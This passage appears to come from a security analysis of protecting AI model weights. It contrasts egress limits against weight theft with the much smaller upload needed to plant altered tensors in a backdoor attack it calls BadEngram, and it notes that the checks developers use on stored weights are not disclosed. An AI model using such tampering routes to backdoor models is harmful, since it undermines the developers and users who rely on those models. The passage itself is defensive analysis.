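Some of these measures do much less against tampering. If a limit allows one megabyte per second to leave a data centre, stealing 140 gigabytes would take about 39 hours, which gives staff time to notice. The six tensors in the BadEngram attack would total about 66 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so an attacker could upload altered versions in about a minute at the same speed. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't apply to that upload. Requiring two people to approve access helps against both threats if it covers changing the weights as well as reading them.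 Keeping fewer copies makes theft harder but leaves less to recover from, so a developer has to protect its backups as carefully as the originals.

No frontier developer appears to have published a detailed account of how it checks its stored weights for tampering, including where it keeps the reference hashes and whether its servers verify every read. Developers may run such checks without disclosing them, since a detailed description could help an attacker. The instructions IBM and NVIDIA publish for their signed models cover only the copy a customer has downloaded.
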